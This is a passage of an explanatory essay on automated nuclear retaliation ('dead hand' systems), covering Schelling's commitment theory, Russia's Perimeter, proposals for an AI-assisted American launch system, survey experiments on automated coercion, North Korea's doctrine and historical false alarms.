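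A threat of nuclear retaliation can deter an attack, but carrying it out afterwards may achieve nothing, so an attacker might hope that the victim will decide not to retaliate. A country can remove that hope by making its retaliation impossible to call off. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, Schelling wrote that a country able to do this credibly "would not even be crazy to arrange it so", provided the Soviets understood the consequences and could control themselves.

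Schelling doubted that the American government could convince the Soviets its retaliation would be automatic, because they would expect it to find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance". A leader can say that retaliation is automatic without making it so. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, angrily told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues at the table repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling acknowledged that this might intimidate somebody, but he did not want American deterrence to rest on a similar ritual.

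Schelling was writing mainly about threats that are hard to believe, such as an American promise to fight a nuclear war for France. He began the chapter by noting that nobody doubts the United States would defend California. This limits how far his argument supports a dead hand, because a country that has just lost its cities will seem willing to retaliate even without a machine. An attacker is more likely to doubt whether anybody will be alive and able to give the order.

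Governments have also tried to bind themselves without machines. In 1949, Norway directed its officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Switzerland gave its soldiers similar instructions in 1940. Schelling thought these rules were mostly for discipline and morale but might also help deter an enemy who knew about them.

### The enemy has to know

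In the house example, Schelling called the bet "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand it. The same problem arose in 1962, when American sailors dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, so the torpedo could not deter them.

Perimeter's secrecy weakened it as a deterrent, even if the system helped to restrain Soviet leaders. When told about it, former CIA director James Woolsey said, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's military industry department, was among those who wanted to tell the adversary about an automatic mode. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes his complaint that the proposal had not received enough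 attention.

During the Cold War, the United States kept a command post in the air around the clock so that somebody could order retaliation if a Soviet attack destroyed Washington. Thompson told KPBS (2009) that the effect was not very different from Perimeter's, except that the Americans told the Soviets about it to deter them.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggest in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that Perimeter did eventually influence the United States. They write that after learning of it, Washington used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. This would be rare evidence that a dead hand deterred something, but they don't say when it happened. Their claim is also hard to reconcile with George Shultz's statement that he had never heard of Perimeter, and with the fact that experts began publishing articles about it only in the early 1990s,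 around the time the Soviet Union collapsed.

Announcing a dead hand does not prove that it exists. A rival can photograph a missile submarine in port, but it cannot see whether a computer will launch missiles without a human decision. The rival might doubt even a real system, since a government could gain from pretending to have one. Revealing how the system works would make it more believable, but would also help the rival disable it.

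If a dead hand has an off switch, an attacker could also pressure leaders to use it. Schelling made a similar point about the house sale, where the seller could find the person who had taken the buyer's bet and pay them to cancel it. A system that nobody could switch off would be more convincing, but it would have the fault that led Kahn to reject his doomsday machine.

### An American dead hand

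Lowther and McGiffin originally argued that attacks could now arrive so quickly that a president could be dead before making a decision. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch.

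They considered three ways to deal with this without automation. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of attacking first when intelligence showed an enemy was preparing to strike, or station missiles near its rivals so that they faced the same danger and had a reason to negotiate. They found drawbacks in all three and suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry one out.

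Luke O'Brien, a weapons analyst, replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that Russia's new weapons had not shortened the president's time to act. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which a missile releases to manoeuvre towards a target, make it harder to predict where the warhead will land, but they are slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance and so give the president more time. Poseidon, the nuclear torpedo, cannot reach the command headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could surprise Washington, but that had been true for decades.

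Horowitz raised a broader objection, telling the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a country with a secure second strike can tolerate some loss of warning time because it can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means a first has already happened, and they count the American deaths among the harms of waiting. But retaliating faster would not stop the missiles already in flight. It could save American lives only by deterring the attack or by destroying weapons that the enemy had not yet fired.

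In 2024 Lowther and McGiffin described how a president would use the system. Soon after the election, the president would go through a comprehensive set of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the option closest to the one chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response chosen for it. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the enemy, hoping to deter it.

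This automatic mode goes further than a dead hand such as Perimeter, which was meant to respond only after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. It would respond to weapons still in flight, whether or not the president was alive and in contact, which would amount to launch on warning without a human decision at the time.

Lowther and McGiffin accept that it may seem implausible for a president to choose responses in advance. They reply that nobody can know until a president tries, and that a choice made calmly in peacetime is better than one made in a few minutes by somebody who has never practised. The second point is somewhat persuasive because, as they note, presidents do not take part in the military's nuclear exercises, but it supports making presidents practise more than it supports automatic mode.

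A list of scenarios also cannot cover every possible attack. O'Brien argues that controlling escalation requires current information, such as the state of one's own forces and the damage to the population. The system would answer an unforeseen attack with the response chosen for the "closest" scenario. In manual mode the president could reject a poor match, but might hesitate to overrule both the machine and his own earlier choice. The Bulletin describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they did trust it, and afterwards they reported supporting evidence that had never existed.

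O'Brien also doubts that the system would have reliable information about what was happening. An enemy could feed false data to American sensors before a crisis, and fighting could destroy the sensors and the networks that carry their reports. A computer playing the board game Go, by contrast, always has complete information about the board. Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 design partly addresses this problem. It would use several algorithms of different designs for each function, and all of them would have to agree before the system passed on a result. If they disagreed, a human would step in. Lowther and McGiffin compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that the holes do not line up, and to the existing practice of checking satellite reports against radar.

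The rule would reduce false alarms, but it would also make retaliation less certain. Suppose that each of three algorithms detects 90 percent of attacks and mistakes 1 percent of harmless events for attacks, and that their errors are independent. All three would mistake only one in a million harmless events for an attack, but they would all detect only 73 percent of real attacks. In another 27 percent they would disagree, and the system would need a human when there might not be one. If the algorithms received the same false data or learned from the same simulated attacks, they could also all make the same mistake.

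In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin called AI "no panacea" and said it might ease the time pressure "to a small degree". In 2024 they said it should be used only for narrow tasks and opposed using any general AI. O'Brien would use AI to sort intelligence and leave decisions to people. He suggests mobile command posts, letters of last resort for American submarines, or a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, all of which he considers affordable and well understood.

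### What automation adds to the odds

To compare these alternatives with a dead hand, we can split retaliation into three steps. Enough weapons must survive the attack, a launch order must reach them, and the crews must comply. If the steps are independent, the chance of retaliation is the product of their probabilities. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much each change could matter.

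| Arrangement | Forces survive | Order arrives | Crews comply | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders must give the order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Leaders have better backup communications | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 58% |
| Dead hand sends the order to crews | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 68% |
| Dead hand launches without crews | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 86% |
| Dead hand without crews, but few weapons survive | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1 | 19% |

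In this example, a dead hand raises the chance of retaliation from 36 to 68 percent. Better communications would provide most of that increase while leaving the decision to people, so automation itself adds only about 10 percentage points. A dead hand also does not protect the weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* describes the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's argument that deterrence depends on what a country "would have left" after an attack.

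Crews might also be less willing to obey an order they thought a machine had written. Compliance would have to fall from 80 to 42 percent before the dead hand in the third row became no better than relying on the leaders.

The starting figure of 0.5 may be too pessimistic for the largest nuclear powers. Blair (1993) wrote that the American and Russian militaries both held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack, although it was widely believed that they had to get codes from their presidents. If surviving commanders can send a valid order, killing the president is less likely to prevent retaliation, so a dead hand adds less deterrence.

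Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of these chances. On average, an attack benefits the attacker only if the gain from attacking is larger than the loss from retaliation multiplied by the chance of retaliation.

Raising the chance of retaliation from 36 to 68 percent therefore changes the attacker's decision only if the gain is worth between 36 and 68 percent of the loss. At 10 percent, human retaliation already deters the attack, while at 90 percent the attacker goes ahead despite the dead hand. Removing the crews as well extends the range to 86 percent. An attacker who thinks there is only an even chance that the dead hand is real would estimate the chance of retaliation in the third row at 52 percent, so the range would end there.

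A 36 percent chance of retaliation would already deter most governments, because few would value any gain at a third of the loss of their major cities. The main exception is a government that expects to be attacked anyway. Its gain from striking first includes all the damage it hopes to prevent, and could easily be so large that only a dead hand would deter it, or that even a dead hand would not. This calculation also assumes that the attacker weighs gains against losses, which a panicked leader might not do.

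### Would advanced AI create a need for one?

AI could change these figures by helping an attacker find weapons, intercept missiles or disrupt the sending of orders. Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that the ability to strike back would probably survive. Submarines are the hardest target because seawater blocks radar and the oceans are huge and noisy. AI could search for them by combining sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of faint wakes, but defenders could use decoys that play recordings of submarines. An attacker would have to find every submarine at once, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

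Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider missiles on trucks more exposed, because AI is good at recognising vehicles in satellite images. But a government can hide the trucks under netting, build decoys or drive the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced technology. Winter-Levy cites a possible American missile defence system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. An attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation against the real targets.

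In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming a rival has been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make it cheaper. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, a country with a large lead in AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. It could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival without comparable AI could not build countermeasures fast enough.

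Pimpale's figures do not quite support this. In his hypothetical example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, and AI then cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold cut he predicts would only make the two cost the same. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and overheads make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Eliminating those costs entirely would reduce the cost of their products to between a half and a third of what it is now, so most of the tenfold saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale expects savings there too, and larger ones in defence than in commercial work.

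The disagreement is partly about speed. Winter-Levy accepts that rivals could be dangerously vulnerable for periods if AI advanced faster than they could adapt. As a partial precedent, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for some of the time between the 1960s and the 1980s, though never good enough to destroy them all. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that nuclear weapons would mainly buy time against a country with far superior AI. According to the essay, China could use that time to develop its own AI, but Russia and smaller nuclear powers probably could not.

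Whether this justifies a dead hand depends on what AI threatens. If AI exposes submarines and trucks, the last row of the table applies, and a government would do better to buy decoys or more submarines. A dead hand is more useful if AI threatens the leaders or their communications. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, perhaps by delaying a response while the attacker hunts for surviving weapons. A dead hand could retaliate during that delay, unless the hackers disabled it too.

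A dead hand could also matter if AI limited the damage from retaliation without preventing it. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over whether limiting the damage would change much. Most academics think that destroying 90 percent of a rival's weapons would achieve little, because the rest would still be devastating, but American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. Suppose that an attack offers a gain worth 5 percent of the loss from full retaliation, and that AI cuts this loss by nine-tenths. The gain is then worth half the remaining loss, so the attacker would strike only if the chance of retaliation were below 50 percent. A dead hand that raised the chance from 36 to 68 percent would therefore deter the attack.

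Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, imagine an especially drastic dead hand that would launch unless somebody sent a coded signal at regular intervals. Killing everyone who could send the signal would guarantee retaliation. They call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because of the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

Fear of a rival's AI could lead a government to want a dead hand before that AI exists. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* cites two leading scholars who warned in 2006, and again 17 years later, that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending. A rival could see new satellites or interceptors, but Winter-Levy points out that it might not see a sudden improvement in how the United States used AI to analyse intelligence it already collected. A government that could not tell whether its submarines were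 still hidden might build a dead hand to be safe.

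## Can a state use automated launch to coerce others?

A dead hand protects the state that builds it, but a government could also use automated launch to take something from another state. It might invade a neighbour and announce that a computer will fire a nuclear missile at any country that comes to the neighbour's aid. Unlike a dead hand, this system would operate while the leader who switched it on was still alive and in contact. It would be meant to convince other governments that the leader could no longer change his mind.

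### Why targets disbelieve nuclear threats

Coercion means using threats to get something from another state without fighting for it. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Deterrence keeps a state from doing something it has not yet done, such as attacking. Compellence makes it change course, for example by withdrawing its troops or abandoning an ally.

Compellence, which means using threats to make a state change course, is usually harder than deterrence. A government that never attacks can say it never meant to, but one that withdraws after a threat has visibly given in. People also tend to be more determined to keep what they have than to gain something new, and a concession can leave a state weaker against the next demand.

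A nuclear threat made for gain is also hard to believe. If Russia seized a small neighbour and then fired a nuclear weapon at Britain for resisting, Britain could fire back, and the neighbour would hardly be worth losing Moscow. Using a nuclear weapon against a country that had none would still harm the attacker politically and economically, and probably bring lasting stigma. The target knows this and may treat the threat as a bluff.

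The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied past cases and found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states do more than defend themselves. Sceptics like them point to the Kargil War of 1999. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

Other scholars think such threats can work if a state raises the risk of a war that nobody wants. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together on a mountain. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one who steps closer to the edge makes a fatal slip more likely, and the other may give in to stop him. Governments take some ordinary threats seriously. American intelligence agencies at one point put the likelihood of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed, according to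 a New York Times report that Schwartz and Horowitz cite.

Automation would take this kind of risk-taking further. A leader who gives launch authority to officers in the field, or puts missiles on high alert, still leaves the final decision to someone who may refuse to start a suicidal war. A computer would carry out the threat whatever the consequences, unless its programmers had designed it to take them into account. People would still have to build the system and switch it on, and they might be able to override it.

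### An invasion of Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this argument in three British surveys, of 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. They asked respondents to imagine a crisis in 2030 in which the war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia. As a NATO member, Britain has promised to help defend Estonia, and it leads the alliance's force there.

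Putin then threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version of the scenario, he keeps control of the decision. In the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants learned in both versions that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and those who read the automated version also learned that the system was on.

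Each member of the public read one of these versions, and Schwartz and Horowitz compared the two groups. There were too few MPs to split into groups, so each MP read both versions in random order. An earlier draft of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also describes a vaguer warning that everyone read first. In that warning, Putin told NATO not to attack his forces and said Russian radars and satellites could detect an attack, but he did not mention nuclear weapons.

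Schwartz and Horowitz registered their predictions before running the surveys. They expected the automated threat to make people more likely to believe that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line, and more willing to back down. They also expected people to feel more threatened by Russia, favour more military spending and be less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, all of which would disadvantage Russia in the long run. Finally, they expected more people to fear that Russia would launch by mistake.

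| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear change |
| Willingness to back down | Up | Up, but possibly by chance | Up; support for crossing the line fell 9 points |
| Belief that Russia would launch by mistake | Up over 13 points | Up | No clear change |

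In the first survey, automation raised people's average estimate of the chance that Russia would launch by 12.3 percentage points. If automation made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such surveys. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) put the rise at over 13 points. They describe a public sample of more than 1,000, so that figure probably comes from the second survey.

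The share of people who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9 percent to 20 percent in the first survey. But between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it, depending on the version they read. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to Britain's promise to Estonia and to a suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

The predicted drawbacks for Russia did not appear. People who read the automated version did not feel significantly more threatened, want more military spending or more strongly support keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz think that any explicit nuclear threat, even without automation, pushes these attitudes about as far as they will go.

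People did think an accidental launch was more likely, which could help a state frighten others into backing down. But an accident could happen whether or not NATO crossed the line. Backing down would reduce the risk from a malfunction only if Russia then switched the system off, and Russia might prefer to leave it on until its hold on Estonia was secure.

### Why MPs gave way to a threat they did not find more believable

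The MPs put the chance that Russia would launch at about 39 percent whether Putin or a computer was in control. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated.

This result is less certain than the public's change in belief, because nine points among 117 MPs is a net change of about ten people. The p-value (the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if automation made no difference) was about 0.02, which is consistent with a true effect of roughly 1 to 17 points.

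On the full seven-point scale, the MPs' average answer moved only from 2.8 to 3.0 towards backing down, with a p-value of about 0.04 in the draft. The draft's tests appear to be one-sided, which halves the p-values compared with the usual two-sided tests, and the published p-value for the nine-point gap is about double the draft's. If the same correction applies to the full-scale result, it falls just short of significance at the conventional 0.05 threshold.

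Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public does, although few MPs are nuclear experts. This could explain why the MPs gave lower estimates than the public, most of whom thought Putin would carry out an explicit threat. But it doesn't explain why automation made no difference to those estimates. An MP who expected fear of retaliation to restrain Putin should have worried more about a computer, which fear can't restrain.

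The MPs may have assumed that Putin could still stop the launch. In the first public survey, participants read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, but Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might have an override. The wording cannot fully explain the result, because the public in the second survey read the same text as the MPs and still found the automated threat more believable. Perhaps politicians find it especially hard to imagine another politician giving up that decision.

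Schwartz and Horowitz offer two reasons why MPs might have backed down anyway. First, the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. This explanation requires a dislike of uncertainty itself, which many people have, because an MP who weighs outcomes by their probability should treat a confident estimate of 39 percent the same as a shaky one. Second, the MPs may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for yielding to an unprecedented machine than to an ordinary threat.

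The public results also suggest that belief in the threat was only part of the reason for backing down. In the draft, Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that changes in belief accounted for over a quarter of automation's effect on people's willingness to back down, so other causes could account for most of it. In the second survey, people found the automated threat more believable but did not become clearly more willing to back down, the reverse of what happened with the MPs.

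A leader could get most of the effect on MPs without automating the threat. Going from the vague warning to an explicit threat under Putin's control moved MPs 0.39 points towards backing down on the seven-point scale, and automating the threat added another 0.18. An explicit threat also made the public less willing to support any military action, including action without missiles or strike aircraft, which would not have crossed Putin's line.

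These are all opinions about an imaginary crisis, and politicians may act differently in a real one. A few weeks after the MPs took the survey, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Russia's nuclear rhetoric would not deter Britain from supporting Ukraine, though he had good reason to say so in public whatever he thought in private.

### Bluffing and proof

The participants had read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, so they did not have to wonder whether Putin was lying. A real government might have no such confirmation. It would then have reason to suspect a bluff, because leaders hate to give up control over such decisions and bluffing would spare Putin the risk of a malfunction.

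Bluffing about having switched on an automated launch system becomes less useful as more leaders do it. As an invented example, suppose that a leader would carry out an ordinary nuclear threat 20 percent of the time, that an automated system would launch 90 percent of the time, and that 10 leaders in 100 would really switch one on. If the other 90 all pretended to have done so, only a tenth of the claims would be true, and a government that heard one should put the chance of a launch at 27 percent. If only 10 of the other 90 bluffed, half of the claims would be true and the chance would be 55 percent. Even a claim that is probably false adds to the target's fear, as the rise from 20 to 27 percent shows. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise argue that an automated threat doesn't need to be fully believable to work.

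A leader with a real system would therefore want to show that he was not bluffing. He could stage a test instead of revealing how the system works, but a test like Perimeter's in 1984 could not show that the system is on now or that nobody can turn it off.

Public statements offer weaker proof, but they may still be somewhat persuasive. A leader who announces that he has switched on the system risks his reputation, because governments that catch him lying will be slower to believe his next threat. Schwartz and Horowitz note that even autocrats face this risk to some extent, and that private warnings can also be persuasive. The most convincing evidence would probably come from the target's own spies, through intercepted messages or people inside the programme. A government that wanted to be believed might let the spies find such evidence, but they would then have to consider whether it had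 been planted.

An automated threat is easier to believe from a leader who is losing a war and has little left to lose, or from an autocrat who does not trust his generals to obey. It is harder to believe when the state making the threat has little to gain. Recent advances in AI have removed one reason for doubt, since few people would now assume such a system is technically impossible.

Schwartz and Horowitz want NATO to rehearse its response to a threat of automated launch. They also suggest that governments negotiate a treaty against automated launch and announce that they will punish any country caught building an automated launch system, for example with sanctions. They oppose such a system for NATO itself because they think the risks of malfunction, hacking and escalation outweigh any bargaining advantage.

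### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea has come closer than any other state to announcing an automatic nuclear response. Its 2022 law calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* says the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", and interprets the clause as a warning against decapitation, which American and South Korean forces have simulated in joint exercises. The trigger is broader than Perimeter's, since somebody could decide that Kim Jong Un's command was in danger while he was alive and in full contact with his forces. Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons analyst, thought the clause might mean that a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim died, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*.

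In March 2026, North Korea also amended its constitution. In May, The News International's *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (2026) and Fox News, which cited The Telegraph, reported that the new text required nuclear retaliation if Kim was killed. A translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) does not support these reports. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says that he "may also delegate" their use to the state's nuclear command organisation. It doesn't mention an automatic strike. The translation is of a text that South Korea released, but Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026) says that the version North Korea put online in November is consistent with it.

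The amendment may have changed little in practice. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear authority, but 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) finds the idea already in the 2022 law and concludes that the constitution probably just made existing plans public. 38 North's reading is more convincing, because either a machine or someone other than Kim would have to order a strike that must follow an attack on his command, and there is no public evidence of such a machine.

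Delegation has its own credibility problem. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* predicts that the command organisation will remain largely nominal because Kim holds all real authority. South Korea might therefore doubt that he has given anyone else the means to launch. But it could not safely assume that he hadn't, and this uncertainty may be enough for Kim's purposes.

A threat to retaliate if one's leaders are attacked is a deterrent, but it can also make coercion easier. South Korea's war plans include precision strikes on North Korea's leadership. If killing Kim would no longer prevent a nuclear launch, those plans would frighten him less, and the Institute for the Study of War warns that he might risk more provocations on the peninsula. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, argues that the arsenal as a whole has already moved beyond protecting the regime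 and now serves to coerce South Korea, with long-range missiles meant to make the United States hesitate to intervene.

It would be hard to tell how much the automatic clause contributes to any South Korean caution. Han estimates that North Korea has about 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can make enough material for 7 to 18 more each year. Those weapons alone could make South Korea cautious, whether or not their launch was automatic.

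### Medvedev and the Dead Hand

Russia has not made a threat like the one in the experiment, but Dmitry Medvedev hinted at one in 2025. Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was arguing online with President Trump, who had given Russia a deadline to stop fighting in Ukraine. After Trump told him to watch his words, Medvedev replied on Telegram on 31 July that Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand", which he ironically called nonexistent, could be.

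The next day, Trump announced on Truth Social that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov played down the announcement, noting that American submarines were always on duty, and advised everyone to be careful with nuclear rhetoric.

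Medvedev's remark was closer to the vague warning in the survey than to either of the explicit threats. He drew no red line, did not claim that anyone had switched the system on, and does not command Russia's nuclear forces. If he hoped to make Trump back down, the immediate effect was the opposite. Trump's deadline passed on 8 August without new sanctions on Russia itself, and he met Putin in Alaska a week later, but nothing on the public record connects either event to Medvedev's post. Trump's reply was about as hard to check as the remark that provoked it, since outsiders could not see whether the submarines had moved.

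## How could a dead hand start or worsen a nuclear war?

A government that uses automated launch to frighten others also risks the system making a mistake. Analysts usually discuss this danger in terms of strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear state feels pressure to strike first. Horowitz notes that stable rivals can still go to war, but only if one of them deliberately chooses to. A dead hand could start a war that nobody chose, or give a frightened enemy a reason to attack.

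### False alarms

In the earlier example, a warning program that was right on 99.999 percent of days still raised about as many false alarms as real ones. In a crisis, an alarm is much more likely to be real because an attack is more likely. Suppose a sensor catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, a million such days would include about one attack and 100 false alarms, so about 1 percent of alarms would be real. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand. A million such days would include about 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would catch about 990, and still only about 100 false alarms, so about 91 percent of alarms would be real.

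If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, the chance that an alarm that day is real is 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*)).

The sensor works equally well in both cases. Only *p* differs, and nobody can measure it. Leaders who estimated *p* at one in a thousand when it was really one in a million would treat an alarm as very probably real when it was almost certainly false. These leaders would also be the most likely to have switched on a dead hand.

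A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so an alarm from both would be right 99 percent of the time even if the chance of an attack was one in a million. But suppose that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a common cause, such as a faulty computer that handles the data from both. Both would then give a false alarm on about one day in 100,000, and an alarm from both would be right only 9 percent of the time. A third sensor with the same weakness would barely improve that figure.

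| Sensors that must all agree | Alarm is right if attack chance is one in a million | Alarm is right if attack chance is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 91% |
| Two, fully independent | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Two, with a tenth of false alarms in common | 9% | 99% |
| Three, with a tenth of false alarms in common | 9% | 99% |

Agreement between algorithms has the same limit. Three programs that analyse data from one satellite would all receive the same misleading glare, and programs trained on the same simulations could make the same errors. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, ask whether the United States should require two AI systems with different algorithms and different training data. That would help, but two separate sets of simulated attacks could still reflect the same mistaken idea of what an attack looks like.

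### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and President Carter's airborne command post took off without him. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned that the alarm was false.

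The National Security Archive traces the false alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* more specifically blames a technician who put a training tape into a NORAD computer. It adds that officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that radars and satellites showed no sign of an attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the lack of satellite confirmation settled the matter after six minutes.

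On 3 June 1980, American command posts received another false warning, and missile crews again got preliminary launch warnings. Three days later, the computers produced almost the same information. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that some bomber crews started their engines. A declassified briefing published by the National Security Archive describes displays that suddenly showed 200 or 2,000 missiles and differed between command centres. It attributes the error to a faulty computer chip. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, notes that accounts of the episode still differ on some details.

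Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally mislead. According to Time, he also assured Carter that there was no chance anyone would take an irretrievable action because of ambiguous computer data. Brown could say this because people stood between the computers and the weapons.

Russia had its own scare on 25 January 1995, when a radar detected a scientific rocket launched off Norway. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* explains that the rocket looked like an American submarine missile on course to explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The Nuclear Museum quotes James Woolsey's later testimony that Russia went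 on "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". Russia Matters reports that Podvig thinks writers have seriously exaggerated the danger, though an American expert wrote in 2013 that a global nuclear war had almost begun.

As most accounts describe Perimeter, none of these alarms would have made it launch, because no nuclear weapon had exploded and the leaders were still in contact. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2024 would have been more vulnerable to such alarms, since it would respond to missiles in flight. Their rule that all the algorithms must agree would probably have returned the decision to a person in 1979, if each algorithm took its data straight from the sensors and not from the computer with the error.

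A dead hand that waits for explosions is much less likely to be set off by an ordinary false alarm, although an alarm could still lead frightened leaders to switch it on. Officers caught false alarms in 1979 and 1980 because they had enough time and information to compare one source with another. In a system that acts on warning alone, pressure on the operators to launch would remove that check.

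### Silence mistaken for death

Perimeter also requires a loss of contact with the leadership, but a power cut or a software fault can cause silence too.

Requiring broken communication links as well as a detected explosion gives little protection against a single event that can cause both. Suppose that the links fail on one day in 1,000 and that something registers on the sensors as a nuclear explosion on one day in 100,000. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about once in 270,000 years. But an accidental explosion near the command centre could trigger the sensors and break the links at the same moment. If half of the events that registered as nuclear explosions also broke the links, both conditions would hold about once in 550 years. These rates are invented, and an accident matters only while the system is on.

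A conventional war could also cut the links. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) cites the nuclear expert James Acton, who warns that some communications systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Each side would have a strong incentive to attack these systems just to win the conventional war, and could badly damage the other's nuclear command.

Players in a large war game were quite willing to attack such systems. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, put 580 people into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state. In one scenario, an equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, more intense scenario, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons. Others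 learned that the enemy had one that could do the same to them. A third group had the weapon and also faced an enemy that had it, and in a fourth group neither side had it.

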